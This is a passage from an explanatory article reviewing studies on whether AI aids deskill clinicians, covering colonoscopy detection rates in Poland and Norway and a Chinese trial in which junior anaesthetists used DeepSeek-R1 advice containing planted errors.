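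Cheng and Chouldechova reasoned that Allegheny's senior workers had learned to find and interpret information across the county's databases by working without the score. But the junior workers, who had learned the job with the score, were just as good at correcting scores that were too low.

### Endoscopists in Poland

Researchers can measure this more directly in medicine by counting what doctors find when the AI is off. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma or cancer. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of colorectal cancer.

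*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI for marking possible polyps in late 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. It excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while staff got used to the system.

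| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience, so the study concerns the loss of an established skill and not its development. They seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. An endoscopist whose attention has lapsed could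 recover much faster than one who has lost the skill.

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients examined without AI in the second period were also younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The analysis adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was at least 60, but not for exact age. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

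The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. An earlier trial found that this device raised detection by about 20%. If it did the same here, the detection rate for the patients examined with AI would have been about 21% without it, close to the endoscopists' 22.4% with the AI off. Either the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, or the endoscopists had become worse even with the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them were also doing worse than usual without it.

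The fall was also uneven. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as they would if luck had contributed to those early rates. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the study's result as a hypothesis for further research, which seems right.

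### What happened when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial followed endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp she judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

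| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. The inexperienced group appears to have kept more than half of its gain (36.3% in the last column) because its better detectors performed most of the colonoscopies in the final period. The three of the seven with the lowest detection rates at the start performed only 14, 17 and 25. If everyone had kept her original rate, the group's figure would still have risen to about 36%. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for who performed each colonoscopy, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (an odds ratio of 1.03).

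The trial therefore found neither lasting learning nor lasting loss, but it can't rule out either. For the inexperienced group, the confidence interval runs from about 27%, a fall, to about 39%, a rise. For the experienced group, it includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The two studies may both be right. When the researchers measured unaided detection, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that abandons its AI more than one that keeps it and depends on its doctors to notice what it misses.

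Pedersen and colleagues report that a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster, and those with low rates showed no significant change. But the study ran for three years, and people may improve over that time for many reasons. Pedersen and colleagues' own trial has the same problem, because the inexperienced endoscopists' last period came on average about 17 months after their first. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

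Even the inexperienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so their results may not apply to someone who learns the procedure with AI from the start. The inexperienced group also found more polyps than their experienced colleagues in every period. Pedersen and colleagues think this group may have examined the bowel more carefully or overestimated the size of polyps. If they were more careful, they had more to lose by relying on the AI.

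### Junior anaesthetists with DeepSeek-R1

In *Bridging the experience gap*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether an LLM could bring junior anaesthetists up to their seniors' standard. At a hospital in Guangdong, China, they randomly assigned 32 juniors with one to three years' training to work alone or with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another 16 anaesthetists, with at least 15 years' experience, worked without AI. Everyone wrote plans for the same 20 cases. The juniors with AI drafted each plan before reading the model's advice, then revised it. Two experts scored the final plans out of 100 without knowing who had written them.

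| | Juniors alone | Juniors with AI | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.7 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| Comprehensiveness | 53.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| Safety | 70.7 | 90.3 | 94.3 |

The juniors with AI scored far higher than the juniors without it and didn't differ significantly from the seniors on any of the three scores. This doesn't establish that they equaled the seniors, because the confidence interval for accuracy runs from 4 points ahead of the seniors to 15 points behind.

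AI closed more than 90% of the gap between juniors and seniors in cases involving drug treatment or blood pressure and circulation, but only 48% in those involving airway management. Yang and colleagues suggest that airway decisions depend more on pattern recognition from hands-on work, which would fit Klein's account of expertise.

The researchers had also planted errors in the model's advice on five of the 20 cases. Two were wrong doses, such as milligrams instead of micrograms. Two ignored a serious reason not to give a treatment, such as a badly narrowed heart valve, and one misstated how quickly a muscle relaxant works and wears off.

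| Planted error | Juniors with AI who detected it | Seniors who detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 11 of 32 (34%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Ignored danger | 9 of 32 (28%) | 29 of 32 (91%) |
| Wrong timing | 2 of 16 (13%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| All | 22 of 80 (28%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |

This large gap isn't a fair measure of how much better seniors are at catching an AI's mistakes, because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose errors that seniors would easily detect and juniors might overlook. The seniors also answered without AI, and the paper doesn't explain how they could detect errors in advice they hadn't been given. If they were counted as detecting an error whenever they wrote a sound plan of their own, the 91% measures how often they knew the right answer, not how often they would have resisted a confident wrong one. The radiologists who read mammograms with false suggestions did much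 worse than 91%, even when they were very experienced.

The juniors' 28% is easier to interpret, because they did see the advice. The average junior missed between three and four of the five errors. If the graders had given no marks for safety when a junior missed an error, the group's average safety score could not have exceeded 82, but it was 90. Either the graders gave substantial marks to plans that contained a dangerous error, or some juniors avoided an error without getting credit for detecting it. A hospital that looked only at the overall scores would conclude that these juniors were nearly as safe as their seniors.

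### Matching a senior and catching the aid's mistakes

A junior can match a senior's answers by copying an aid that is usually right, but to catch the aid's mistakes she has to know something that would make her doubt its answer. The Guangdong experiment shows that juniors' answers can improve enormously with an aid while they remain poor at catching its mistakes. It doesn't show whether using the AI made the juniors worse at spotting errors, because the juniors without AI never saw the wrong advice. Nor does it show whether they learned anything, since Yang and colleagues didn't test them again without the AI.

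None of these studies trained one group of beginners with an aid and another without one, then gave both groups wrong advice. The trial in Pakistan gave participants wrong advice after training, but they were already doctors and the training was about AI.

Those who expect harm mostly reason from how people acquire skills. *Ontological deskilling* describes the concern that trainees who delegate tasks to AI lose chances to repeat them, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns of "never-skilling", in which clinicians rely on AI before they have developed the core skills. It is plausible that a beginner could work through 500 cases with an aid without judging all of them herself.

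Others reply that some old skills stop being necessary. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. The same may happen with some clinical judgements. But the argument works only where technology also handles the emergencies. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge so that they can correct the AI still needs them to recognise a wrong dose.

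The transplant society recommends periodic practice with the AI off. These sessions would also let a department track how its trainees' unaided work develops and compare it with that of trainees elsewhere who learned without AI. To test whether its trainees can catch the AI's errors, the department would need separate sessions with the AI on, using past cases in which the AI's advice was wrong.
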